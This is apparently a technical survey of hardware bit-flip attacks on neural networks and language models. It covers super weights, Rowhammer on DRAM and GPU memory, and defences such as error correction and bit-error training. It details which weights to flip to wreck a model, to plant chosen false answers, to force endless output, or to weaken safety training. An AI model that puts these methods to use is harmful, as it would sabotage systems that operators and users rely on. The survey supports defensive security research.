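Guo and colleagues did not run a control with random flips. *Invisible Hands* (2025) reports that corrupting a randomly picked bit does not disrupt language models, which fits most bit positions but not the top exponent bit. In tests by Galil and colleagues, one random flip in that position reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. The range rule excludes most such flips, so size alone cannot explain the single-flip results.

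The number of flips needed also depends heavily on the search method. On an 8-bit Llama model, progressive bit search reduced MMLU accuracy to zero with three flips. On a 32-bit Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, it stopped after four flips because the loss calculation failed, and a version with the range rule needed 13 flips to reduce SST-2 accuracy to 1%. Guo and colleagues also cite an attack by Almalky and colleagues that flipped 500 sign bits in the same Qwen model and left its accuracy at 94%. A single flip chosen by Guo and colleagues' method reduced it to zero, so the earlier attack failed because its search was weak.

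Bit flips that Guo and colleagues chose using MMLU also reduced two models' scores to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, part of the ARC science test, the same models still scored 32% and 41%, above the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring method probably explains the difference. On MMLU and SST-2, the models had to write exactly the right answer. The software for ARC-Easy normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to the given options. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank those options better than chance.

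### Two sign flips in a mixture of experts

The largest language model in these attacks is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has about 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of two of the largest weights in its early layers, and its accuracy on their mathematics questions fell from 78% to 0%. After 27 random sign flips, its accuracy was 70%. Their method assumes that the weights are stored as floating-point numbers.

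The two flips landed in the down-projections of different experts, expert 68 in layer 1 and expert 82 in layer 3. Most tokens skip any given expert, yet the answer became one sentence repeated over and over. The damage seems to have spread through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. In a test with an exponent flip, the altered expert processed part of the prompt but none of the first several tokens of the answer, and the answer was still gibberish from the start. Unused experts therefore protect a model less than their number would suggest.

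A single sign flip chosen with one gradient pass removed 71.8% of the model's accuracy. Models differed in whether they were more vulnerable to flips chosen from all layers or only from the first five blocks. Qwen3-4B withstood flips in the 30 largest weights of its first five blocks, but its accuracy fell to zero after 14 flips chosen by weight size from all layers. Nemotron Nano 8B failed after 87 flips across all layers, but after only 32 in the first five blocks. A single chosen flip in a top exponent bit of the first five blocks was enough to make each of the three models fail.

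Galil and colleagues also attacked BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, smaller models that classify text. Attacks of one to ten sign flips reduced accuracy by an average of 70% to 83% of its original value. The tests had only two possible labels, so guessing would score about 50%. Average accuracy fell well below that, which implies that the flips often reversed the answers instead of making them random.

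### The few values that carry the computation

In a large language model, a few activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while a typical one was about 0.2. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations they examined in one layer met this definition.

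These values hardly depend on the text. They sit in fixed channels (positions in the list), mostly at the first token or punctuation marks, and stay nearly constant through most layers. Replacing them with their averages changed LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy from 68.95% to 68.94%, but setting them to zero cut it to 36.75%. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as built-in constants, like biases.

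Each token divides its attention among the tokens before it, in shares that add up to 1. Once massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. If the massive activations vanish, that attention shifts to other tokens, and every later layer mixes in information it would normally ignore.

Massive activations arise in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to the hidden values of such a block in an early layer. The block computes each hidden value h by multiplying two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a function σ that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel controls whether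 the massive activations appear. If its value c dominates both sums and both are positive, then

h ≈ (a·c) × (b·c) = ab·c²

where a and b are the weights on that channel. Doubling c makes h four times as large.

The down-projection then multiplies the hidden values by its weights and adds up the products. In an invented example with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 10, h is 600, and multiplying it by a weight of 2 gives 1,200. If all the other products add up to about 1, this product makes up almost the whole output, and reversing the weight's sign changes the output from about 1,201 to about −1,199. Reversing the sign of a weight that multiplies a small hidden value would barely change the output.

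Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found weights that play this part in real models and called them super weights. To find one, they run a single prompt through the model and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. In LLaMA2-7B, this method finds a super weight in output channel 2533, one of the two channels where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, channel 4743 likewise appears in the results of both studies.

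Setting Llama-7B's one super weight to zero halved the model's mean accuracy and shrank the massive activation by 75%. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word in a sentence about winter. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

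Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found the same concentration at a larger scale. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts produce the massive activations, and removing those experts eliminates the activations. The table compares the removal experiments, with scores averaged over several tests that differ between the studies.

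| Model | What the researchers removed | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | its massive activations, at most four | 68.95 | 36.75 | as many median-sized activations: no drop |
| Llama-7B | one super weight | 70.11 | 35.14 | the 7,000 other largest weights: 69.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | three super experts | 70.22 | 55.00 | random experts: 70.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ten super experts | 75.64 | 1.81 | random experts: 75.53 |

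DeepSeek-R1 has about 671 billion weights, far more than any model in the bit-flip attacks, so making a model larger does not by itself seem to spread its computation more evenly. However, removing ten experts is a much larger change than flipping a bit, because each expert holds millions of weights. The damage also depends on the task, since the removal raised DeepSeek-R1's perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but made its long chains of reasoning fail almost completely.

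Qwen3-30B-A3B has one super expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3, and the two sign flips of Galil and colleagues hit the ones in layers 1 and 3. Because the locations match, the flips probably worked by corrupting massive activations. Galil and colleagues attacked the "Thinking" version of the model, which Su and colleagues did not examine, but Su and colleagues found that training after the initial phase did not move the super experts. They also found that removing the three experts led to repetitive, empty text, much like the output after the two flips.

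A bit flip can do about as much damage as setting a weight to zero, or more. In floating point, flipping a super weight's sign bit changes its contribution by twice as much as deleting the weight would. In 8-bit storage, flipping the sign bit brings the largest weights close to zero, which nearly deletes them.

### Limits of the outlier explanation

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test with the published positions, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes for each of 1,000 text samples. This consistency across texts may help explain why flips chosen on one test also break a model on others.

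Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen only for their size from five further models and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by the spikes they cause, and a super weight is not necessarily the largest weight. The result fits the failure of the 30 largest flips in the early blocks of Qwen3-4B, since a large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small.

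Super weights also can't account for every critical flip. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights per model, while Guo and colleagues' single-flip search found as many as 53 critical flips on MMLU in a bfloat16 model, each in a different weight. In Llama3.1-8B, many of the critical flips were in the down-projection of layer 1, the kind of place where super weights occur. After Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, the search still found 18 critical flips, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. In Gemma3-12B, the critical flips clustered in layers 11 to 17, later than super weights would be expected.

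Some of these flips may create a harmful activation instead of destroying a useful one. In the invented example above, a weight of 0.01 that multiplies the hidden value of 600 contributes 6 to another channel. Flipping one of the weight's exponent bits can raise it to 0.16, which may still be within the layer's normal range, and the contribution becomes 96. This explanation would fit the large number of critical weights, but it needs a direct test.

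### Changing particular answers

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a bit-flip attack that makes a model give false answers to selected prompts while it answers other questions normally. In one example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. Such an attack is harder to notice than one that makes the model produce gibberish.

The attacker writes the false answer and marks the words that matter, such as the name. The attack then lowers

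L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(target token)

where the sum runs over the n tokens of those words, and p is the probability that the model gives each one. If the probability of a single target token rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 6.9 to 0.7. The rest of the sentence does not count, so the attack puts all its effort into the false name.

In each round, the attack ranks possible flips by the same kind of score as the single-flip attack and keeps the best 100. It then re-ranks them by how much they lower this loss, with a penalty for any damage on MMLU and ordinary Wikipedia text. The attacker also includes related questions whose answers should stay the same. The attack makes the best flip and repeats the process for up to 50 rounds.

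Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan report success with fewer than 50 flips on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, using reading, mathematics and trivia questions. The larger number is unsurprising, since the flips must change one answer and leave the others alone. Class-directed attacks on image classifiers also need more flips to be precise. An ordinary question brings out the false answer, so the attack does not need a special pattern in the input, as a backdoor in an image classifier does.

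*SilentStriker* (2025) has the broader aim of lowering a model's task performance while keeping its text fluent, so users would have to check the content of the answers to notice the damage. Bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training, making it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Answers that do not end

A language model normally stops when it generates an end marker. Without one, it keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, and the operator pays for the extra computation. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that flipping one to four bits made more than 90% of prompts run to the limit in every model tested. The models had between 1.8 and 8 billion weights, and none was a mixture of experts. For LLaMA3-8B, the attacker used four prompts to choose the flips, and all 100 test prompts then ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens, about ten times the length of a 200-token answer.

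### What the attacks need to know

Most of these attacks require the victim's weights and enough memory to calculate gradients through the whole model. The attacker can do this on another machine with a copy of the model.

| Attack | Aim | Information needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | ruin the model | weights, gradients, sample text | LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), among others |
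| SBFA | ruin the model with one flip | weights, gradients from 200 examples | 1.7 to 14 billion weights |
| Sign flips by weight size | ruin the model | weights only | 4 to 30 billion weights |
| Sign flips with one gradient pass | ruin the model | weights, one random input | 4 to 30 billion weights |
| BitHydra | prevent answers from ending | weights, gradients from a few prompts | 1.8 to 8 billion weights |
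| TFL | change selected answers | weights, gradients, the chosen prompts and unrelated text | Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models |

Yu and colleagues published the positions of super weights in a range of openly available models, and in the two fine-tuned versions they name, the positions were the same as in the originals. An attacker who knows which open model a company started from may therefore know which weights to target without seeing the company's own version. *Invisible Hands* finds the most sensitive layer of a given model design, and then the vulnerable weights within it, without using gradients or task data. The attacker can reuse those positions whatever task the victim's model performs. Attackers have no such list of positions for a model that a company trains from scratch and whose weights it keeps secret.

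## From a list of bits to real memory faults

Most studies of targeted bit flips only simulate them. Researchers change the selected bits of a network in software and measure the damage. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these simulations from attacks on real machines, most of which targeted networks held in main memory. In real memory, most bits never flip, a bit that can flip usually does so in only one direction, and forcing it to flip may change others nearby.

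### How repeated access flips a bit

Computers keep running programs and their data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 memory. The cells sit in rows, and reading any cell activates its whole row, which slightly speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. A Rowhammer attack uses this effect to change bits in a row without writing to it, so the operating system's limits on where each program may write do not prevent the attack.

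Newer memory takes fewer row activations to flip a bit. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. *TRRespass* (2020) reports that an early large study found about 85% of the DDR3 modules it tested vulnerable. Makers of DDR4 responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows at once, and the attack in *TRRespass* still flipped bits in roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules. DDR5 has proved harder to attack. Guo and colleagues describe a first successful attack, which worked on only one of ten modules, and a later one that flips bits reliably.

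The direction in which a cell flips depends on whether its charge represents a 1 or a 0. Losing the charge turns a 1 into a 0 in the first case and a 0 into a 1 in the second. A chip usually contains both kinds of cell. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) found the two directions almost equally common in the DDR3 and DDR4 chips it tested.

The direction of a flip matters most for floating-point weights, where Hong and colleagues found that only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage. About half of the weak cells therefore can't be used to cause such damage. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the sign bit changes the value by the same amount in either direction.

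### Matching weak cells to chosen bits

An attacker first has to survey the memory to learn which cells flip and in which direction. The operating system places data in pages of 4,096 bytes. The attacker can flip a chosen bit only if some page of memory has a cell that flips in the right direction and is at the same position within the page as the chosen bit.

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) builds this condition into its search for bits. Its method ranks bits by gradient, much as progressive bit search does, but skips any bit without a suitable cell in the test machine. With between 2 real flips in DDR3 memory (for MobileNet-V2) and 24 (for ResNet-18), it reduced 8-bit networks of 11 different designs to about the accuracy of guessing or below. (The paper counts 12 because it attacked VGG-11 on two datasets.) Flipping the bits took less than ten minutes per network, but surveying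 the memory took about five hours for each of a module's 16 banks, the blocks of rows in a memory chip.

These counts are higher than in simulation. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 24, 23 and 23 flips, compared with medians of 13, 11 and 11 when Rakin and colleagues assumed that any bit could flip. Memory limits may explain only part of the difference. When Yao and colleagues removed those limits for ResNet-20, their search still needed 20 flips, compared with 21 in the real attack.

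Their test memory was also very vulnerable, with about 600,000 weak cells in a 4-gigabyte module, or one bit in 57,000. A page has 32,768 bit positions and each can flip in two directions, which makes 65,536 combinations of position and direction. If the weak cells are spread evenly, each combination occurs about nine times in the module, so nearly every bit of the network has a matching weak cell.

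Yao and colleagues simulated better memory by keeping only a random sample of the weak cells. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, along with the estimated share of a network's bits that would still have a matching weak cell. The estimate assumes that the weak cells are evenly spread and that the attacker can use the whole module.

| Weak cells kept | Bits with a match (estimate) | AlexNet and VGG-11 | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
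|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | over 99.9% | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| 60,000 | 60% | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| 6,000 | 9% | succeeded | succeeded | fell short, at 15.75% accuracy |
| 600 | 0.9% | succeeded | failed | failed |

An attacker can lose more than nine tenths of the possible targets and still ruin most of these networks, because many different sets of bits will work. Yao and colleagues found sets of 13, 18 and 20 flips that each ruined VGG-16. The attack on ResNet-20 fails after fewer targets are lost. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, compared with 138 million in this version of VGG-16, so there are fewer substitutes when the best bits can't be flipped in the available memory.

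Guo and colleagues found even more weak cells on the machine they used for *TFL*, the attack that makes language models give false answers to selected questions. Two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules contained 5,490,033 flippable bits, about one in 12,500. Of these, 2,736,537 flipped from 0 to 1 and 2,753,496 from 1 to 0. By the same estimate, each chosen flip would have about 84 possible places in memory. The main attacks needed only 3 to 14 flips per model.

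However, Guo and colleagues searched for the bits on a server with two A100 graphics cards and then used this old desktop machine to flip them. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills about 16 gigabytes, twice the machine's memory. The survey therefore shows that old main memory has plenty of suitable cells, but not that an attacker could flip the same bits on the hardware that normally runs such a model.

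### Stray flips

Hammering a row to flip one weak cell can also flip others in the same page. In a survey by Yao and colleagues, more than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells. The extra flips made the attack less effective, which fits the earlier finding that flips can have conflicting effects on the loss. Yao and colleagues therefore developed a more precise form of hammering that left the other bits unchanged.

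Stray flips are a bigger problem for a backdoor, which has to leave the network's ordinary behaviour intact. *ROBBIN* tested this on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different makers, in which between 7.1% and 60.9% of the surveyed pages had weak cells. The attacks it repeated included the single-flip backdoor of Li and colleagues, which had barely lowered accuracy in their own tests. On the three modules, stray flips in exponent and sign bits reduced the accuracy of a 32-bit VGG-16 from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7%.

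The attack in *ROBBIN* accounts for the stray flips by evaluating all the flips that hammering would cause in a page of memory. It uses the page only if their combined effect strengthens the backdoor and keeps accuracy above a limit. On all three memory modules, it reached a success rate close to 90% with accuracy above 83%, for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 in both 8-bit and 32-bit form. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 70 to 86 flips, and accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. An owner who checks accuracy could notice this loss.

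Much of the success rate also comes from the trigger. Before any flips, the trigger pushed 62% of images into the attacker's class in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the 32-bit version. On the module where *ROBBIN* made this comparison, the flips raised these rates by 33 and 41 percentage points, to 95% and 90%. The plan also works only for the module that the attacker surveyed, since even chips of the same type have different weak cells.

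### Does tolerance of random errors help the attacker?

A network that tolerates random errors should also tolerate an attacker's mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from *ROBBIN*, which repeated the backdoor attack from *Don't Knock!* on an 8-bit VGG-16. Hammering changed as many as 3,409 bits, far more than the attack intended, yet accuracy fell only from 93.6% to about 92%. The network had roughly 120 million weight bits, so the error rate was about 0.003%. A small loss is expected at this rate, since Stutz and colleagues found that a comparable 8-bit network lost only about one percentage point at a rate of 0.1%.

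The tolerance protected the network's ordinary answers, but the backdoor worked on only about 63% of triggered images. Stray flips may have weakened the backdoor, but so may the limit of one planned flip per page in *Don't Knock!*. The 32-bit VGG-16 had no such tolerance, and its accuracy collapsed, which would make the attack easy to notice.

So storing weights as 8-bit integers, which helps a network tolerate accidental errors, can also help a backdoor attacker stay hidden. An attacker who only wants to destroy the network gains nothing from this tolerance, because stray flips would often make a 32-bit network collapse. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared two networks that differ only in their tolerance. *ROBBIN* also hammered each page long enough for its weak cells to flip consistently, and a more precise attacker would cause fewer stray flips for the network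 to tolerate.

### Graphics memory

Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* was the first attack to flip bits in that memory. It tested four memory banks on each of three Nvidia cards, for 30 hours per bank, with error correction off. It found eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but none on an RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM memory. The attacker's program must also share a card with the victim's network and have data in the same memory bank. Nvidia's options for dividing a card's memory between users, or for giving one user the whole card, prevent this.

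The attack on five 16-bit ImageNet classifiers mentioned earlier used four of the eight flips. Two were in a top exponent bit, and either one alone cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two were in mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

*GPUHammer* made 50 attempts per network, each flipping a bit in a different random weight, and reported the worst result. For one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average across the five networks. Because the choice of weight hardly mattered, the attack does not show that an attacker can make a dozen chosen flips on a GPU. In 32-bit versions of the networks, none of the available flips landed on a top exponent bit.

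The number of flips reported on GPUs rose quickly in 2026. Hu and colleagues tested 25 Nvidia cards from the Ampere and Ada generations and found nearly all the RTX A6000 cards vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported far more flips on four Ampere workstation cards. It compares its results with those of *GPUHammer*, *GDDRHammer*, GeForge and GPUBreach, all measured with error correction off.

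| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

(The figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to 95 flips per bank, lower than the average that Hu and colleagues give.)

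The four attacks published in 2026 corrupted the tables a GPU uses to find each program's data, and did not target neural networks. The corruption let an ordinary user's program read and write memory that belonged to others. Hu and colleagues gained access to all the memory of the host, the computer that contains the card. The main demonstration in *GPUThor* was also control of the host. An attacker with that much access could overwrite a network's weights directly, without needing weak cells in the right places or having to keep the number of flips small.

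The largest language models run on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, which use HBM. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM cards they tested, or on those with newer GDDR6 or a faster type called GDDR6X.

An attacker can also interfere with a GPU without touching its memory. *JITterFlip* targeted a single bit in the main processor's memory, in the software that sends work to the GPU. One real flip made four language models produce gibberish, while another made the models about 97 to 125 times slower without changing their answers. The attack left the weights intact, and the attacker needed to know the serving software but not the model.

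### Error-correcting codes

Nvidia confirmed the fault found by *GPUHammer* and recommended turning on error correction. The usual error-correcting code stores a few check bits with each block of data. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it cannot reliably detect three. All eight *GPUHammer* flips were in different rows, so the code would have repaired every one. Error correction takes up 6.25% of the A6000's memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. It is off by default on cards with GDDR6.

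Such a code works well when errors are rare and independent. In a block of n bits that each flip with probability p, the chance of two or more flips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

When p is small, this is about n²p²/2, so raising the error rate a hundredfold produces about ten thousand times as many uncorrectable blocks. For a 64-bit word, the chance falls from 13.5% at p = 1% to about one in 50,000 at 0.01% and one in 500 million at 0.0001%. At 1%, about 2.7% of words contain three or more flips, enough to escape detection.

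Rowhammer bit flips on GPUs are now dense enough for this to matter. Lin and colleagues infer that Nvidia's error-correcting code protects blocks of 16 bytes, and they searched four memory banks on each card for blocks with two flips. The table compares their counts with the number expected if the same flips were at random positions.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Blocks with two flips, expected by chance | Blocks with two flips, found |
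|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

The close match suggests that the attack does not need flips to cluster, because with enough flips, some share a block by chance. The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips.

Those counts come from cards with error correction off. Lin and colleagues could turn it on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not allow it. On the A6000, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. In one other case, three bits flipped in the same block. The code treated them as a single flipped bit and flipped a fourth to repair it. The card then reported a successful correction and continued with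 the wrong data.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the host. They could use the detected errors because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. Taking control with the detected errors required a common hardware protection on the host to be switched off, but the silent error worked even with it on.

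Error correction, like a network's tolerance of random flips, is thus much weaker when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. In a gigabyte of memory divided into 16-byte blocks, it would take about 300,000 flips at random positions to put three in the same block once on average, whereas an attacker who could choose the positions would need only three. Rowhammer can flip only weak cells, so three of them must already lie in one block, which is why *GPUThor* needed so many flips to find a few useful combinations.

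A silent error could leave a network running with a changed weight, whereas a detected one would shut it down, which its owner would notice. Even one silent error could be serious if it changed a top exponent bit, but the A6000 produced only one across four banks, about half a gigabyte of memory. An attacker with so few silent errors to choose from could not make a dozen chosen flips. None of these studies damaged a network on a GPU with error correction on.

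## Whether hardening against random errors protects against chosen flips

Instead of protecting the memory with error correction, engineers can train the network to withstand more bit errors. Stutz and colleagues hardened image classifiers against random errors in this way and then attacked them with chosen flips. Their study is the most direct test of whether protection against random errors also works against an attacker.

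### Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −c and c. During training, any weight outside this range moves back to the nearest limit:

w ← min(c, max(−c, w))

Clipping helps because training still favors confident answers, which require a large gap between the class scores. A network with small weights can produce that gap only by using many of them. Smaller weights alone would not help, because the step size shrinks with the largest weight. A flip would therefore still change a weight by the same proportion, and shrinking all of a classifier's weights together usually leaves its decisions unchanged.

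Suppose a unit has to reach a sum of 2 from inputs that all equal 1. Without clipping, one weight could be 2 and the rest near zero. Flipping the top bit of that weight changes its integer from 127 to −1, and the sum drops to about 0. If clipping limits each weight to 0.1, the unit needs 20 weights at the limit. The same flip in one of them lowers the sum only to 1.9, so an attacker needs about 20 flips to bring the sum near 0.

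Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped CIFAR-10 network to be less confident, giving the right class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. At a bit error rate of 1%, its robust test error was 29.40%, compared with 13.08% for the same network trained normally and 32.05% without clipping. Most of the benefit of clipping had disappeared, as expected if the explanation is right.

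Too tight a limit increases the error. With c = 0.05, the network misclassified 5.44% of images without bit errors and 7.18% at a bit error rate of 1%. With c = 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and the two figures rose to 7.10% and 8.18%. Setting a separate limit for each layer worked better, because layers differ widely in the size of their weights. One such network misclassified 4.71% of images without bit errors and 6.53% at the 1% rate.

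### Training on random errors

Random bit error training puts fresh errors into the weights at every step. Let B be the network's stored bits and B̃ a copy in which each bit has flipped with probability p. Training minimises the average of

L(f(x; B), t) + L(f(x; B̃), t)

where t now stands for the correct labels. The first term preserves accuracy when the memory is free of errors. Each training step works as follows:

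1. Clip the weights and round them to 8-bit integers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of images.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p and compute the gradient again with the damaged weights.
4. Combine the two gradients and use them to update the original fractional weights, which contain no bit errors.

On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives a loss of about 2.3, training introduces bit errors only after the loss falls below 1.75. Errors from the start can stop the network from learning at all.

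The method works only if the errors keep changing during training. Stutz and colleagues also trained a clipped network on one fixed pattern of bit errors at a rate of 2.5%. It misclassified 7.41% of images with that pattern, but 61.59% with random patterns at the same rate. A similar network without clipping got worse when the bit error rate was lowered to 1%, misclassifying 14.14% of images instead of 7.87%, even though the remaining flips had all been present in training. These networks had adapted to particular wrong bits, which would help little against an attacker who flips others.

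Networks trained on bit errors that changed during training tolerated new error patterns, including those measured on two real chips. At a random error rate of 1.5%, the ordinary network misclassified 68.65% of images. Clipping alone, with a limit of 0.1, reduced this to 12.22%, and also adding random errors at a rate of 1% during training reduced it to 8.65%.

### Training on chosen flips

Adversarial bit error training replaces the random flips with an attack. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst set of flips within a budget N:

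minimise over the weights: max L(f(x; B̃), t), subject to D(B̃, B) ≤ N

with at most one flip per weight. The training step stays the same, except that a short attack of ten iterations chooses the flips. The loss on the attacked weights can be ten or a hundred times the normal loss, so Stutz and colleagues also cap the size of the gradients. They found the training very sensitive to the settings of the attack.

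Progressive bit search is too slow for this purpose because it takes one to two seconds per iteration and adds flips a few at a time. A projected-gradient attack replaces it. This attack moves all the weights freely in the direction that raises the loss, then undoes every change that the flip budget does not allow.

1. Start with a random number of random flips, up to the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacker's images and move all the weights a step in the direction that raises it.
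3. Round the weights to integers and compare them with the originals. Keep the changes in the N weights that moved furthest and restore the rest.
4. In each weight kept, retain only the most significant bit that changed.
5. Repeat from the second step.

For example, if the second step moved a weight from 5 (00000101) to 12 (00001100), two bits would change. Keeping only the change to the higher bit would give 13 (00001101).

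Each iteration of the attack takes about 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, however many bits it is allowed to flip, and the attack can undo a flip that no longer helps. Stutz and colleagues ran 100 iterations on 100 images and measured the damage on 9,000 others. They attacked all the weights, only the first layer or only the last, with and without a target class.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of images misclassified in the worst of 80 runs. All four networks use robust quantisation, and the clipping limit is 0.05.

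| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.89 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| Clipping | 5.34 | 20.48 | 60.76 | 79.12 | 83.93 |
| Clipping and random errors (2%) | 5.42 | 14.66 | 33.86 | 54.24 | 80.36 |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 5.54 | 15.20 | 26.22 | 55.06 | 77.43 |

Training on random errors gave these networks some protection against chosen flips. With 320 chosen flips, the network trained this way still classified about two thirds of the images correctly, while the ordinary network did no better than guessing. The training lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point when there were no flips. Stutz and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive, because training an image classifier on randomly disturbed images generally gives no protection against images that an attacker has altered.

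Training on the attack itself was hardly better than training on random errors. It gave lower error at 320 and 640 flips but higher error at 160 and 480. Those last two differences were less than one point, which is probably too small to be meaningful in a comparison of single networks.

The protection was mostly gone by 640 flips. That many flips is a lot for an attacker, who must find a suitable weak cell for each one, but it is only about one in 69,000 of the network's bits. The same network design, trained with clipping and random errors, tolerates hundreds of thousands of random flips.

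### How much of the protection comes from clipping

Every network trained on random errors in this test also had clipped weights. The next table shows how many percentage points clipping alone took off the error, and how many more training on random errors took off.

| Chosen flips | Fall from clipping | Further fall from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 70.7 | 5.8 |
| 320 | 30.4 | 26.9 |
| 480 | 12.1 | 24.9 |
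| 640 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

At 160 flips, the smallest budget, clipping provided 92% of the improvement. Random error training contributed more as the number of flips grew, and at 480 flips it provided about two thirds of the improvement. Quoting the result at only one of these budgets would give a misleading picture of how much random error training adds to clipping.

The split also depends on which method is added first. The comparison includes no network trained on random errors without clipping, so some of the fall credited to clipping might have occurred with random error training alone. When Stutz and colleagues tested the two methods separately under random errors, clipping preserved the network's confidence slightly better. Random error training without clipping produced a wider spread of weights, with more very large ones, which would tend to increase the effect of each flip. Random error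 training therefore probably needs clipping to give this much protection.

### Why random errors help against an attacker

Stutz and colleagues attribute the result to the number of random bit errors in training. At an error rate of 2%, a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights receives about 880,000 random flips at every step, about 110,000 of them in most significant bits. The attacker makes at most 640 flips, so each training step involves at least 1,375 times as many flips as the attack.

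The numbers need to be so unequal because the effects of random flips partly cancel. By a rough calculation, if every top-bit flip has an effect of the same size, 110,000 random flips typically do about as much as √110,000, or roughly 330, chosen ones. Training at this rate would therefore prepare a network for about 330 chosen flips. The measured protection was still substantial at 320 flips and had nearly gone at 640. This agreement may be partly luck, since a real attacker picks flips with unusually large effects. Because of the square root, though, doubling the number of chosen flips a network can withstand would take about four times as many random flips in training.

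Repeated exposure to the same flips should also help. At a rate of 2%, each top bit flips in one training step out of 50, so thousands of steps include nearly every harmful single flip many times, and a network that depended heavily on one weight would keep doing badly in training. But a particular set of five top bits flips together only about once in 312 million steps. Random error training can therefore remove single points of failure while leaving the network open to sets of flips that do harm only together. This would be consistent with protection that fades as the attacker flips more bits, but no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

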